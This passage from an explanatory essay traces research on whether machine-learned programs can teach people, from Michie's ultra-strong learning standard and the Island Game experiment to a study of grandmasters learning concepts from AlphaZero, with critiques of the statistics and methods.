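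This approach repeats Simon's answer to complexity, and it depends on someone knowing how to divide the problem. An expert could divide the chess endgame with a pawn and a rook, which players had studied for centuries, but nobody had the concepts to do the same for two bishops against a knight. In 1987 Stephen Muggleton, who had studied under Michie, built a program called Duce that proposed intermediate concepts and asked an expert to name or reject each one. Muggleton and Michael Bain later limited each definition in a chess program to about seven clauses, to match human short-term memory.

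### Testing whether a program can teach

In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for a program that learns. The weak standard requires only that the program get better as it sees more data. The strong standard also requires it to state what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong standard further requires it to teach this to people, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

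The ultra-strong standard is better than the judgements of readability that Michie had relied on until then, because people may find an explanation clear and still learn nothing from it. But Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) note in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that researchers in the 1990s mostly defined learning by accuracy alone because accuracy, unlike comprehensibility, was easy to measure.

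Muggleton and colleagues therefore also measured comprehensibility. According to the *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), they defined it as the average accuracy with which people can classify new cases after studying a program briefly and then putting it away. In their experiment, people could not reliably work out a relation from examples, but could apply it correctly after reading a definition that a program had learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes this as the first demonstration of Michie's ultra-strong standard.

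Ai and colleagues then tested whether a learned program could also make people worse. They measured its effect as the difference between two average scores:

$$\text{effect} = \text{accuracy after an explanation} - \text{accuracy after studying alone}$$

Ai and colleagues used noughts and crosses, but three trials with the ordinary game showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. They therefore disguised it as the Island Game. Its nine squares became territories on three islands, and a player won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. People recruited online chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, half also saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned. The researchers compared 29 people from each group who had middling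 scores on the initial test.

The explanations made no difference in positions that a player could win in one move. For a win in two moves, the rule was to make a move that gives you two threats and your opponent none, and people who saw it did better than those who studied alone ($p = 0.028$). For a win in three moves, the rule described a threat, the opponent's reply and then the two-move rule again, and people who saw it did worse ($p = 0.005$).

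The harm is better established than the benefit. Because there are three kinds of position to compare, a cautious researcher would require $p$ to be below about 0.017, and only the evidence of harm meets that threshold. Both results come from a few people playing one simple game.

Ai and colleagues explained the harm by the number of rules a learner might have to consider. In their model of the game, there are about $2^{5n}$ possible programs with $n$ clauses. University students describing their strategies in words managed at most about four clauses, or roughly a million programs. The three-move rule had seven clauses, or about 34 billion programs. People may have learned part of it and applied that part wrongly. This "cognitive window" resembles Michie's human window, with one limit on what a person can learn and another on what they can carry out. However, Ai and colleagues estimated the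 limit from the same experiment it was supposed to explain, so it still needs a separate test.

Breaking a difficult rule into steps might help people understand it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that beginners understood a sorting method better when they were taught the simpler parts first. Fluent writing may not be enough. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning: LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy* (2025) found that explanations written by large language models, the kind of AI behind present chatbots, were not yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy.

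### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Its knowledge is in the weights of a neural network, which guides a search through possible moves, so it has both features that put a program outside the human window. But McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many familiar chess concepts in the network, although it had never seen a human game.

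Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. At each step, the activity of one layer of the network is a list of numbers, $z$. They searched for a second list, $v$, mostly zeros, for which the score $v \cdot z$ was higher throughout the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Each such $v$ was a candidate concept, illustrated by other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line also scored higher.

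Schut and colleagues next tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on less than a fifth of the concept's examples, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games did not represent those concepts better than human games did. About 17 in every thousand candidates survived.

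Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts between them. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, and solved a new set based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
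| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small. With this spread of results, it must be at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. The gain is still probably more than chance, but much less certain than reported.

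The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues checked that the early AlphaZero learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. They did not run this check with the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to expect strange moves. They acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this level are less susceptible to it, and they call the study a proof of concept.

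In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that works only because the pawn had moved. A person can follow this once somebody points out the pawn. But Schut and colleagues had to supply that description themselves, and they warn that it may not capture the whole concept. They also say it is not obvious what this puzzle has in common with others illustrating the same concept.

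If the result holds up, AlphaZero comes close to meeting Michie's ultra-strong standard without meeting his strong one, since people learned from it without any explicit statement of its knowledge. Michie had assumed that explicit rules would have to come first. This kind of learning has a serious gap for oversight, because Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who found a mistake in AlphaZero's play would have lost a point.
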